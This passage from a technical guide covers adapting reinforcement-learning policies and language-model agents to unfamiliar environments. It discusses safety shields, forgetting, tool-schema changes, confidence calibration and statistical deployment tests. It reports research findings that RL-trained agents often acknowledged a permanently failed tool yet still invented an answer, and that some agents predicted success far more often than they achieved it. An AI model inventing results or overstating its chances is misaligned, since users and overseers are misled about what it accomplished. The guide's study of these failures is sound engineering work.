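Adaptation helped in every condition, but half the trials with the heavier load still failed. The comparison also favors adaptation, because the policy without adaptation received a description of an undamaged, unloaded robot. In Kumar and colleagues' table, a policy that relied on an estimate it didn't receive did worse than one trained without the estimate. Developers should therefore compare an adaptive policy with a fixed policy trained on the same range of conditions.

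### Deleting old training data

Developers often train the estimator in rounds. In each round, they collect data with the current estimator, add it to the stored data and train again. Much of the stored data was therefore collected with earlier estimators, which make different mistakes from the final one.

Before deployment, Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) deleted a random share of the stored data after every round of training (*Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*). At 20%, data from the first round has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of surviving four deletions, so newer data gradually dominates. They measured the worst shortfall in return against a policy that knows the true context, as a fraction of that policy's return. Averaged over six simulated environments, deletion reduced the shortfall from 0.82 to 0.53 for a small network without memory, and from about 0.5 to 0.43 for two kinds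 of network with memory. It increased the shortfall from 0.57 to 0.62 for a network with over five times as many parameters. These figures use the best of three deletion rates, which favours deletion.

It is less clear that the age of the data explains the benefit. Experiments on two of the environments compared random deletion with other ways of using less data. The small network did best with a fresh random sample from all rounds, which doesn't favour new data (0.67, compared with 0.94 for random deletion). The paper's theory covers a simpler case, the deletion of one random example. For large datasets, the theory's condition for a benefit can hold only if the training data differ from the data in deployment. Developers should treat deletion as a setting to tune for each network.

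### Settings the adapter never trained on

An adapter produces an estimate even in settings unlike any it trained on. In *LOAD*, Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026) trained a four-legged robot to cross narrow beams with loads of up to 8 kg. Their policy combines explicit estimates of the robot's mass and balance with a network that summarizes recent movement in whatever form helps the policy. In simulation, the robot crossed an 8 cm beam in 95.3% of trials with 8 kg on one side, but only 69.8% with 10 kg.

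The mass estimates became less accurate above 8 kg, which was part of the problem. But a policy that received the true values also got worse with loads of 10 to 12 kg, because it had never learned to walk with them. A better estimator couldn't have fixed that.

*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for policies that learn from recorded data. They did nearly as well on new tasks within the range of the training tasks, such as an intermediate running speed, but often much worse on tasks outside that range. A developer can widen the training range and also treat large errors from a dynamics model, like those in the section on uncertainty, as a sign that the adapter's estimate is unreliable.

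### Adapting through memory

A policy with memory can also learn to adapt without a separate estimator. OpenAI's robot hand adapted this way within an episode. Meta-reinforcement learning extends the idea by training a policy to maximize its total return over several attempts at the same task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a policy may accept a lower return in early attempts in order to learn about the task. It can therefore learn when to test the floor without anyone calculating a threshold.

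This requires varied training tasks. In their grid world, adding training environments or reward functions improved results on new tasks, but agents needed many of both to do about as well on new tasks as in training. They also trained simulated humanoid robots to copy human movements under varying wind and gravity. Adding a network that infers these conditions from history reduced the tracking error by 8% in conditions like those in training, but by only 4% in unfamiliar ones.

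In-context reinforcement learning does the same with a frozen network that takes a long history of states, actions and rewards as input. In one common method, developers record PPO agents as they learn many tasks, then train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each next action. On a new task, the transformer can improve with experience as those agents did, but without any change to its weights.

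The improvement can be unstable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that one unlucky episode could lower returns for many episodes afterwards. They also trained the transformer to predict its expected return, and added each prediction to the history. Average returns rose in all six types of grid task they tested. The share of episodes that scored at least 5% below the previous one fell in five types, for example from 4.9% to 0.2% in a door-unlocking task, but rose from 3.7% to 5.2% in one of the two types with lava. After training on all six types together, the transformer also improved with experience on four new types.

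A longer history doesn't always help. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, points out that a longer history contains more evidence but can also contain more outdated evidence. If a robot has taken 100 steps on carpet and then five on ice, about 95% of its history is from the carpet. Discarding old steps would help on the ice, but the robot would have to learn about carpet again when it returned.

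### A safety shield during adaptation

A policy that is still learning about its setting may try actions that do damage. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield that checks possible actions against a budget. The budget limits the total cost of an episode, such as the number of times the robot may scrape a wall. Several networks predict how much cost will follow each action, and the shield uses the highest prediction, Q. If B is the remaining budget and π(a) is the policy's probability for an action, the shield gives the action a weight of

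π(a) × exp(−max(0, Q − B))

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. (For continuous actions such as steering, it samples a few candidates from the policy and weights them by the exponential term alone.)

Suppose the remaining budget is 2, and the policy chooses between a shortcut with a predicted cost of 5 and a detour with a predicted cost of 1. It initially gives the shortcut a probability of 0.7 and the detour 0.3. The shortcut exceeds the budget by 3, so its weight becomes 0.7 × e⁻³ ≈ 0.035, while the detour's stays at 0.3. The probability of taking the shortcut therefore drops from 70% to about 10%. Both networks' predictions and the policy's choices change as the history grows, but the networks' parameters stay fixed.

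The table compares the same kind of in-context policy with and without the shield in three of the five test environments.

| Environment | Return without shield | Return with shield | Cost without shield | Cost with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Four-legged runner | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Two-legged runner | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

The shield made the two-legged runner too cautious, possibly because the shield's learned model predicted that environment least accurately. In the other two environments, a simulated point robot and a simulated car had to find goals among obstacles they couldn't sense from a distance. Both were less safe with the shield at first, and became safer with it only from the third episode for the point robot and the second for the car.

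The shield may be acceptable when the early harm is limited to scrapes against a wall, but not when a delivery robot could fall down the stairs in its first episode. The budget for such a fall must be zero, and Kwon and colleagues found that the shielded policy exceeded its budget mainly when the budget was close to zero. They prove bounds that depend on the errors of the learned models, and state that their analysis doesn't certify the safety of the running system.

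### Deciding whether the weights need to change

If neither estimation nor memory is enough, the developer can continue training after deployment. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) distinguish between settings where an agent can reuse its world model, those where it should adapt the model, and those where it has to learn something new. They tested the easiest case, in which the rules of movement stay the same and only the place changes.

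In one study, researchers trained two kinds of world model in one room of a grid world, froze them, and measured how well they predicted the next state elsewhere. When the models received the agent's coordinates, errors grew in other rooms, even in an exact copy of the training room 26 or 39 cells away. When the models received the distances to the nearest obstacles, errors stayed much more stable. When they received both, the results fell in between, so the models hadn't learned to ignore the coordinates.

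Mesbah and Wu chose distances because they don't change when a room is moved, so real sensors will probably give less clear-cut results. They also measured prediction errors rather than returns. Still, a developer whose delivery robot fails in each new building should check the model's inputs before retraining it. Replacing building coordinates with distances to walls may avoid the need to retrain the model for every building.

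### What weight updates can break

Training in a new setting can erase skills learned in an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Agents using PPO or Drama, a world-model method, lost earlier skills after switching tasks. Agents using SAC kept them as long as enough old experience remained in their replay buffer, the store of past steps they train on. If a delivery robot's buffer holds a million steps and each building adds 50,000, the first building's data will be gone after 20 more buildings.

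Developers can't yet predict which skills an update will damage. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that nobody has quantified how forgetting relates to the similarity of tasks in reinforcement learning. Networks can also lose the ability to learn new tasks. Many remedies for both problems work in simulation, but *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) notes that researchers have tried few of them on physical systems.

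Even a successful update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If a delivery robot updates its weights every night, the thousand safe deliveries it made yesterday were made under a different policy from the one it runs today. A safer procedure is to update a copy, test it in both old and new buildings, and keep the previous version in case the new one fails.

Freezing the weights doesn't entirely remove this problem, because a policy with memory can behave differently after a long history than it did in a short test. Developers should test such a policy with histories as long as those in deployment, including some where the floor changes halfway through.

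## Preparing language-model agents for new environments

A language-model agent can read about an unfamiliar environment before it acts there. Suppose a developer trains such an agent to book couriers for deliveries that the robot can't make. The agent receives a written task, descriptions of the available tools and the history of the episode so far. It acts by writing text, such as a call to a tool named "book_courier". The model has already learned what a courier is and roughly how booking works from pretraining on large amounts of text, so reinforcement learning starts from a policy that may succeed some of the time.

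The interface is often the unfamiliar part of a new environment. Another company's courier-booking tool may have a different name, split one booking into three calls, or expect weights in pounds instead of kilograms. An agent that knows a lot about couriers can still enter the wrong weight for every parcel if it assumes the wrong unit.

Developers often train these agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts each task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward R with the rest of the group:

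A = (R − average of R) / standard deviation of R.

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive A more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, A is 1.73 for the successes and −0.58 for the failures. If all eight fail, A is zero for each and the agent learns nothing from the task. Pretraining therefore matters partly because it makes a first success likely.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

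*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B) in one text environment at a time and tested them in five. The five are WebShop (a simulated online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items), ALFWorld (household tasks) and BabyAI (a grid world). The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts per task. Each row is a test environment, and each column after the second is a training environment.

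| Tested in | Untrained | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.59 | 86.50 | 47.07 | 38.30 | 34.31 | 10.25 |
| SearchQA | 31.19 | 33.28 | 46.12 | 32.19 | 29.59 | 29.41 |
| TextCraft | 33.63 | 40.75 | 35.25 | 80.88 | 36.13 | 39.25 |
| ALFWorld | 26.56 | 24.13 | 16.75 | 31.50 | 92.00 | 28.13 |
| BabyAI | 67.00 | 79.21 | 80.33 | 77.95 | 72.91 | 88.79 |

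Training raised the score by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. Of the 20 scores in other environments, 15 rose and 5 fell. The 3B model gained an average of 3.3 points in other environments, where 13 of its 20 scores rose.

Training on SearchQA, which uses a related skill, produced the largest gain, raising the WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole request into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. ALFWorld and SearchQA were the hardest environments to transfer to, perhaps because they accept only valid actions and give little feedback. For example, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." after every invalid action.

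Training on BabyAI lowered the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop doesn't, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent had come to depend on the list. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation. Model size also changed the effect of TextCraft, which was the best training environment for transfer in the 7B model and the worst in the 3B model.

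### Harder tasks and second environments

Skills transferred much better within an environment. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. Training that model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. They also report that training on easy tasks before hard ones usually works best, but in their results this order scored highest in only 5 of the 10 combinations of model and environment.

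In another experiment, Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second. Over the 20 possible pairs, the score in the first environment fell by an average of only 2 points. The largest drop was 9 points, for TextCraft after training on SearchQA. PPO agents forgot far more in the parking tasks of the previous section. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the model scored lower in the second environment than if it had trained there alone, although the average shortfall was only 2.3 points. Xi and colleagues nevertheless say that it matched or exceeded the results of training there alone. Training in all five environments in turn gave results comparable to training on a mixture.

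Gains in environments the agent had never trained in were easier to lose. The agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.30 on WebShop, but further training on BabyAI reduced this to 23.00. An agent trained on WebShop itself scored almost the same before and after the same BabyAI training (86.50 and 86.38). A developer who retests only the training environments could therefore miss lower scores in other environments.

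### Which training environments do the least harm

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning in one environment mostly reduced performance in others. They used Llama-3.1-8B and ran each experiment with three random seeds. In their main comparison, a warm-up trained the model to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld (a simulated laboratory) and its own earlier attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. They then trained it with GRPO in one of these environments or in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

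| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per episode | Average change in success elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

Success fell in all 12 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment. The warm-up may explain why these results differ from those of Xi and colleagues. It had already taught the model skills that later training could erase, whereas their models may still have been learning basics that many environments share, such as how to format an action.

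Liu, Guan and colleagues propose that an agent better keeps its other skills when its training environment has more information in each state and requires harder planning. They measure information in characters and planning difficulty by episode length, counting a failure as 50 steps. Realism mattered less, since training on an abstract puzzle harmed other skills less than training on realistic household tasks. But they compared only four environments, which also differ in other ways, so they can't isolate the effects of these two properties, and they call the evidence indicative.

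The amount of training also matters. Longer training in Sokoban and SciWorld increased the average losses in other environments to 4.7 and 4.0 points, close to the loss from WebShop. But training in Sokoban still did less harm than training in ALFWorld, even though Sokoban success rose more than ALFWorld success did.

### Adding irrelevant text

Liu, Guan and colleagues tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training episodes, without changing the tasks or rewards. For example, a description of a kitchen might also mention that the wall is blue, or that a monitor shows a shopping page. This state randomization resembles domain randomization, but applies to text. The table gives success rates in percent, first without the added text and then with it.

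| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

The added text improved seven of the nine results, but only one of them ended above its level before reinforcement learning. In six more comparisons using a model without the imitation warm-up, four results improved and two got worse, and none returned to its starting level. The method therefore limits the damage more than it creates new skills. Success in the training environment fell by at most 4 points. A developer can choose the amount of text by adding more until success in the training environment starts to drop clearly.

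It is less certain that adding irrelevant text works by making states richer. For the warmed-up model, the benefit was largest after training in WebShop, whose states were already long, and much smaller after training in ALFWorld, whose states were the shortest. The irrelevant text may instead make it harder for the model to memorize patterns, as random actions did in CoinRun.

Agents that wrote out their reasoning before each action also usually kept more of their skills. When Liu, Guan and colleagues turned off this reasoning for the ALFWorld-trained agent, its success rate on WebShop was 1.0% instead of 30.5%. The warm-up helped agents keep their skills in the environments it covered but left them more prone to losing skill in Sokoban, which it didn't cover. After training in WebShop, their success rate in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with the warm-up and barely changed without it (12.5%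 to 12.8%).

### Learning from the results of its own actions

Many websites provide no reliable reward, so developers often train agents to imitate expert demonstrations instead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, extend imitation with the agent's own experience. At each state in a demonstration, the agent also tries several alternatives to the expert's action and records what happens. They use these records in two ways:

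- In implicit world modelling, the agent learns to predict the results of actions before it learns to imitate the expert.
- In self-reflection, the agent compares the results, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trains on the explanation together with the action.

The agents were tested under conditions outside their training data. In BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions, these conditions included missing functions, missing arguments and very long inputs. Scores for ALFWorld and BFCL are success rates in percent, and scores for SearchQA measure overlap with the correct answer.

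| Test | Model | Untrained | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Llama 8B | 18.8 | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen 7B | 4.7 | 64.1 | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| BFCL | Llama 8B | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| BFCL | Qwen 7B | 7.1 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 8.3 |
| SearchQA | Llama 8B | 37.0 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |
| SearchQA | Qwen 7B | 33.1 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.2 |

Both methods beat imitation in every row, and also with a 3B model. In BFCL, very little of what the agents learned by imitation carried over to the altered tasks. Imitation raised the Qwen model's success from 10.6% to 26.7% on ordinary tasks, but only from 7.1% to 7.6% on altered ones.

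These tests changed the conditions within an environment the agent knew, so they don't show how it would do in a new one. Zhang and colleagues also continued training with GRPO on three benchmarks, and agents first trained with either of the new methods ended up performing better than those first trained by imitation.

### When the tools change

A tool schema is the list of tools an agent can call, with their names, descriptions and arguments. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one schema in up to 31 ways that all allowed the same actions. They tested eleven models on the same 2,748 tasks with different versions. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the schema. Even for the two closed models, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, the rate varied by 32 percentage points.

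They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, either on the original schema alone or on seven versions. The table gives success rates in percent for four versions.

| Schema | Untrained | Trained on original | Trained on seven versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 82 | 81 |
| All of a domain's tools merged into one | 36 | 47 | 79 |
| One action spread over several calls | 28 | 30 | 62 |
| Agent must look up a tool's arguments first | 7 | 13 | 75 |

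More practice with the original tools barely improved performance on the difficult schemas, but training on varied schemas restored performance on those it included. Supervised training on several schema versions also helped with new combinations of familiar changes, but not with new kinds of change. On four existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning with varied schemas raised scores by an average of 3 points on schema versions used in training and 0.3 points on others. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) reports broader gains from training that also penalizes the model when its answers differ between interfaces. Its held-out changes include typos and distracting extra tools, which are probably milder than a new calling procedure.

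A tool's description can also be wrong. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), false descriptions lowered success the most, while adding a nonexistent tool or removing a real one lowered it by only about 5 points. An agent that calls a missing tool gets an error message and can try something else. A false description produces no error, so the courier agent could send every parcel by the wrong service.

An agent can recognize an error and still respond badly to it. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on simple map and calculation tasks. The agents trained by reinforcement learning coped better with meaningless tool names and with messages that directed them to another tool. Both kinds of agent did badly when they had to use the tools in reverse order. When an essential tool failed permanently, agents trained by reinforcement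 learning often acknowledged the failure but still invented an answer.

Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed as if every task had a solution. When they added examples of fatal errors to the imitation data, agents correctly refused impossible tasks 99.2% of the time, up from 0.2%. They didn't test an equivalent remedy for reinforcement learning, but a developer could include impossible tasks in training and reward the agent for reporting them as impossible.

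### Whether the agent knows it may fail

An agent could state its chance of success before each task and pass doubtful tasks to a person. This works only if its confidence falls along with its performance. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success on 77% of tasks and succeeded on 22%.

*Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' stated confidence on two benchmarks of command-line tasks. Every model predicted a lower chance of success on the harder benchmark, but its actual success rate fell by more. The average overestimate grew from 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and from 38 to 41 for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A harder benchmark isn't necessarily less familiar, so this is indirect evidence about new environments.

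Training can make stated confidence more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewards an agent at each step with

1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is its stated probability of success and Y is 1 if the episode later succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance is 30%, an agent that states 30% earns 0.79 on average, and one that states 90% earns 0.43. With rewards based on this formula, a 7B agent's calibration error, the typical difference between its stated confidence and its actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in ALFWorld. The agent mainly learned to recognize which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task, so its confidence is better suited to deciding whether to hand over a task at the start than to calling for help midway.

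### What may not carry over from small models

Most of these training experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, often in a single environment. Training in more environments may avoid some of the harm. In *Agent World Model* (2026), reinforcement learning in 10 generated environments severely reduced performance on other benchmarks, but performance improved as the number of environments increased to 100 and then 526. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that average success in four test domains rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, though gains diminished after 500.

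Findings about the effects of particular training environments are the least likely to carry over to other models, because the effects of BabyAI and TextCraft already changed between 3B and 7B models. Sensitivity to tool schemas seems more persistent, but its form changes. In Liu, Tan and colleagues' tests, most open models struggled when one action required several calls, while the closed models did worst with a large catalogue of tools. Even these tests didn't include the most capable models, since gpt-6-luna isn't OpenAI's strongest. Zhang and colleagues' methods still outperformed imitation in a 70B model, but this was tested on ordinary tasks in one web benchmark.

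### A test plan

A developer should compare the trained agent with the untrained model in each new environment. The generalization gap, which is the drop in score from the training environment to a new one, is a poor substitute because environments differ in difficulty. For example, training on ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' agent by 6 points, to 34.31. The agent scored 92.00 on ALFWorld, and the gap of 58 points could be mistaken for a failure to transfer.

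For the courier agent, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, set aside several whole environments with different action formats and kinds of feedback. Keep them out of the warm-up data and the tuning as well.
2. Run the untrained model and the trained agent on the same tasks, with the same prompt, turn limit and surrounding software. Report each environment separately, so that gains in some don't hide a collapse in another.
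3. Rewrite the tools without changing what they can do. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaces tool names with synonyms and then with meaningless labels. Merge some tools and split others too, and include at least one kind of change that training didn't cover.
4. Change how the tools behave, for example by switching units or making an essential tool fail permanently. Count correct answers, justified refusals and invented answers separately.
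5. Ask for the agent's confidence before each task, and check whether it falls as much as success does in the held-out environments.

About 100 tasks per schema are enough for a rough ranking. In Liu, Tan and colleagues' tests, rankings based on samples of that size had a correlation of 0.81 with rankings based on the full set. Measuring transfer takes more tasks. With 100 separate tasks for each model and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 7 points, twice the average gain of 3.4 points that Xi and colleagues found for the 7B model. Using the same tasks for both models usually reduces this error. The developer should also repeat the training, because running more test tasks doesn't measure how much the result varies between training runs.

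## Deciding whether a policy is ready to deploy

To decide whether to deploy a policy, the developer needs limits to compare its test results with. They should write these down before the final tests, because once they've seen the results they could choose limits that the policy meets. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), a method for industrial processes, puts the main choices into a "deployment contract". The contract covers the conditions the policy will face, the failure rate allowed under those conditions, the tolerated risk of approving a policy that exceeds that rate, and the fallback that takes over when the policy shouldn't act.

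### The operating domain

The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the policy may act. For the delivery robot, it might be limited to dry indoor floors, slopes of up to 5°, parcels of up to 10 kg, and buildings with a barrier at every staircase. A sensor or a person must be able to check each condition. "Buildings like the ones in training" is too vague, because nobody on site could tell whether a new building qualifies.

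Writing the domain down early also helps with training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026) found that their learned controllers performed about as well as conventional ones but didn't generalize well enough to unfamiliar conditions. They therefore defined an operating envelope in advance and randomized the spacecraft's dynamics during training so the controller would work throughout that envelope.

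### Separate limits for catastrophes and harmless failures

The acceptable rate of catastrophes should depend on how much the policy will be used. Ten robots making 100 deliveries a day each will make 365,000 a year. If 5% of deliveries time out, staff deal with 50 late parcels a day, which may be tolerable. If 0.1% end in a fall down the stairs, there are 365 falls a year. Limiting falls to one every ten years would require a rate of about 1 in 3.7 million deliveries.

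*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes the twelve criteria that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, uses to approve a software release. One compares predicted collisions per million miles with a human benchmark at each level of severity. A separate criterion sets target rates for improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve. It also covers stops near high-speed routes and their contribution to collisions.

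### What a clean test proves

Suppose the robot makes one delivery in each of n independently chosen buildings, none of them used in training or tuning. If the true rate of catastrophes is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With 300 buildings and no catastrophe, the bound is about 1%. A bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 buildings. If catastrophes do occur, the developer needs more:

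| Catastrophes seen | Buildings needed for a 1% bound | Buildings needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 |

These numbers assume that the developer fixes the number of buildings in advance and tests one policy. If the robot falls once and the developer repairs the policy, the repaired version needs a new set of buildings. A developer who tests 20 versions, each slightly worse than the limit, has up to a 64% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95²⁰). *DEPLOY-RL*'s guarantee has a similar condition, which a developer violates by choosing which policies to submit based on how good they look.

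To support a limit of 1 in 3.7 million, the robot would need to complete about 11 million deliveries in different buildings without a fall. Few developers can run such a test, even in simulation, so most of the protection has to come from physical barriers, searches for failures and a cautious release.

### Why 3,000 deliveries are not 3,000 buildings

Repeated deliveries in one building add little information about other buildings, because they share the same staircase. Suppose a developer reaches 3,000 deliveries by making 100 in each of 30 buildings, and 5% of all buildings have a kind of staircase that the robot always falls down. The chance that none of the 30 has one is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The developer would then see 3,000 deliveries without a failure and calculate an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, when the true rate in new buildings is 5%.

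*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use repeated episodes correctly. The method first calculates a lower bound on the policy's performance in each environment. It then counts how many of these bounds meet a required level, allowing for the possibility that some are wrong. This gives a guarantee about the share of new environments in which the policy meets that level.

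For example, suppose the robot makes 1,000 deliveries in each of 200 buildings without a fall. With the settings from the paper's experiments, the theorem gives 99% confidence that the fall rate is below about 0.9% in at least 93% of new buildings. Treating all 200,000 deliveries as independent would wrongly give a bound of 0.002% on the overall fall rate. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker because the deliveries come from only 200 buildings.

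Testing one delivery in each of many buildings bounds the risk that the robot falls on a single delivery in a new building. It can't distinguish a robot that falls on 1% of deliveries in every building from one that always falls in 1% of buildings and never in the rest. A customer who plans to use the robot every day needs a guarantee about its average performance within a given building.

Both guarantees require the new building to come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the move from simulation to reality to future work. If 10% of deliveries take place outside the tested distribution, the tests don't rule out failure on all of them. A 0.1% bound on the failure rate inside the distribution then gives an overall bound of about 10% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100%).

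### CORE-RL

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, apply such bounds to policies that a company buys without access to their code. The evaluator can only send observations and receive actions. An episode counts as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget. The evaluation works as follows:

1. Run the policy without added noise. Reject it if the upper bound on its failure rate is above 5%.
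2. Choose a grid of noise levels, each combining a level of error in the observations with a level of error in the actions.
3. Run 10,000 episodes at each grid point and calculate the upper bound there.
4. Certify the points where the bound is at most 5%. Together they form the certified region, which GS and colleagues treat as the policy's operating domain.

Any of the bounds at the nine grid points could be wrong. To have 90% confidence that all nine hold, the method calculates each with about 98.9% confidence (1 − 0.1/9).

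They tested four training algorithms on three simulated robots: PPO, a close relative called TRPO, and a version of each that also penalizes unsafe behavior during training. Only 2 of the 12 policies passed without noise, both trained with the safety-penalized version of TRPO. The method checks safety as well as task completion because a policy can complete the task unsafely. With ordinary TRPO, the four-legged robot completed the task in 98.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

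The table gives the upper bounds, in percent, for the four-legged robot that passed. The noise here has a fixed maximum size, given as a share of each variable's range.

| Observation noise | No action noise | 3% action noise | 6% action noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 3% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 6% | 3.6 | 4.1 | 6.9 |

Seven of the nine points are in the certified region. The robot tolerates either kind of noise at 6%, but not both together, so testing them separately would have missed the problem.

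The other policy that passed steers a simple robot to a goal. With normally distributed noise, its bound stayed near 3% when the action noise was 10%, but jumped to 40% when the observation noise was 5%. The certificate covers only the grid points, so the evaluator doesn't know how much observation noise between zero and 5% this robot can tolerate. A finer grid would help, but each added point requires 10,000 episodes.

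Combining safety violations and task failures in one number also produces questionable decisions. At the highest noise level in the table, the method rejected the four-legged robot because it failed the task in 6.2% of episodes, although it exceeded its safety budget in only 0.14%. With no noise, the goal-seeking robot passed even though it exceeded its safety budget in 2.1% of episodes, 15 times as often. Setting separate limits for safety violations and task failures could have reversed both decisions.

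The certificates also depend heavily on the safety budget. GS and colleagues used a budget of 100 per episode, although training had aimed for an average cost of 25. With a budget of 25, the average upper bound over the nine points in the table rises from 3.2% to 80%. Even at a budget of 100, two of the points failed despite the low average, so an evaluator should require every point in the domain to pass.

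The experiments used one training run per algorithm and no physical robots, though they included some tests of delays and changed physics. A certificate of robustness to noise doesn't cover a new building layout or an automatic door.

### Searching for failures

Random tests mostly cover ordinary situations, so testers can use a search to look for failures directly. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing policies, describes search-based methods that run a test, score it and use the score to choose the next one. For the delivery robot, the score could be how close it came to the edge of a staircase. The search would keep the layouts with the closest approaches, alter them slightly and test the robot again.

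Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most likely way a policy can fail. A second program, often trained by reinforcement learning, controls the disturbances in the simulator. Its reward goes up when it causes a failure and down when it uses improbable disturbances. Suppose a violent shove has a probability of 1 in a million, and a slightly slippery step has a probability of 0.05, so three in a row have a probability of 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. If both make the robot fall, the program earns more reward for the slippery steps, which are also more useful for the developer to find.

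Where a search for failures starts also affects what it finds. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the hardest tasks and, if those reveal no failures, spreads its tests evenly over the whole range. *DreamTest* (2026) reruns each case with the final policy and counts only new failures. This avoids exaggerating the search's success by counting known failures again or including failures from earlier in training that the final policy may no longer repeat.

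The share of searched tests that fail doesn't measure how often the policy will fail in use. *CART* (2026), which searches for failures in language models, likewise notes that how its search distributes tests doesn't indicate how common a problem is in the real world. If 40 of 500 searched tests end in a fall, the developer can't conclude that the robot falls on 8% of deliveries. To estimate the real rate, they have to estimate how often the conditions that led to the falls occur. Suppose all 40 falls involve a wet floor at the top of a staircase, and the robot meets this on 1 delivery in 20,000 and falls on half of those deliveries. That adds 1 fall per 40,000 deliveries, or about nine a year for the ten robots. A random test of 3,000 deliveries would have had only a 7% chance of revealing the problem.

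A search for failures that finds none doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate in deployment. Its tests aren't independent draws from deployment conditions, so the formula for bounding the rate after a run of tests with no failures doesn't apply. The developer needs both a search, to find problems to fix, and a random sample of deployment conditions, to estimate the failure rate after the fixes.

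### Releasing the policy in stages

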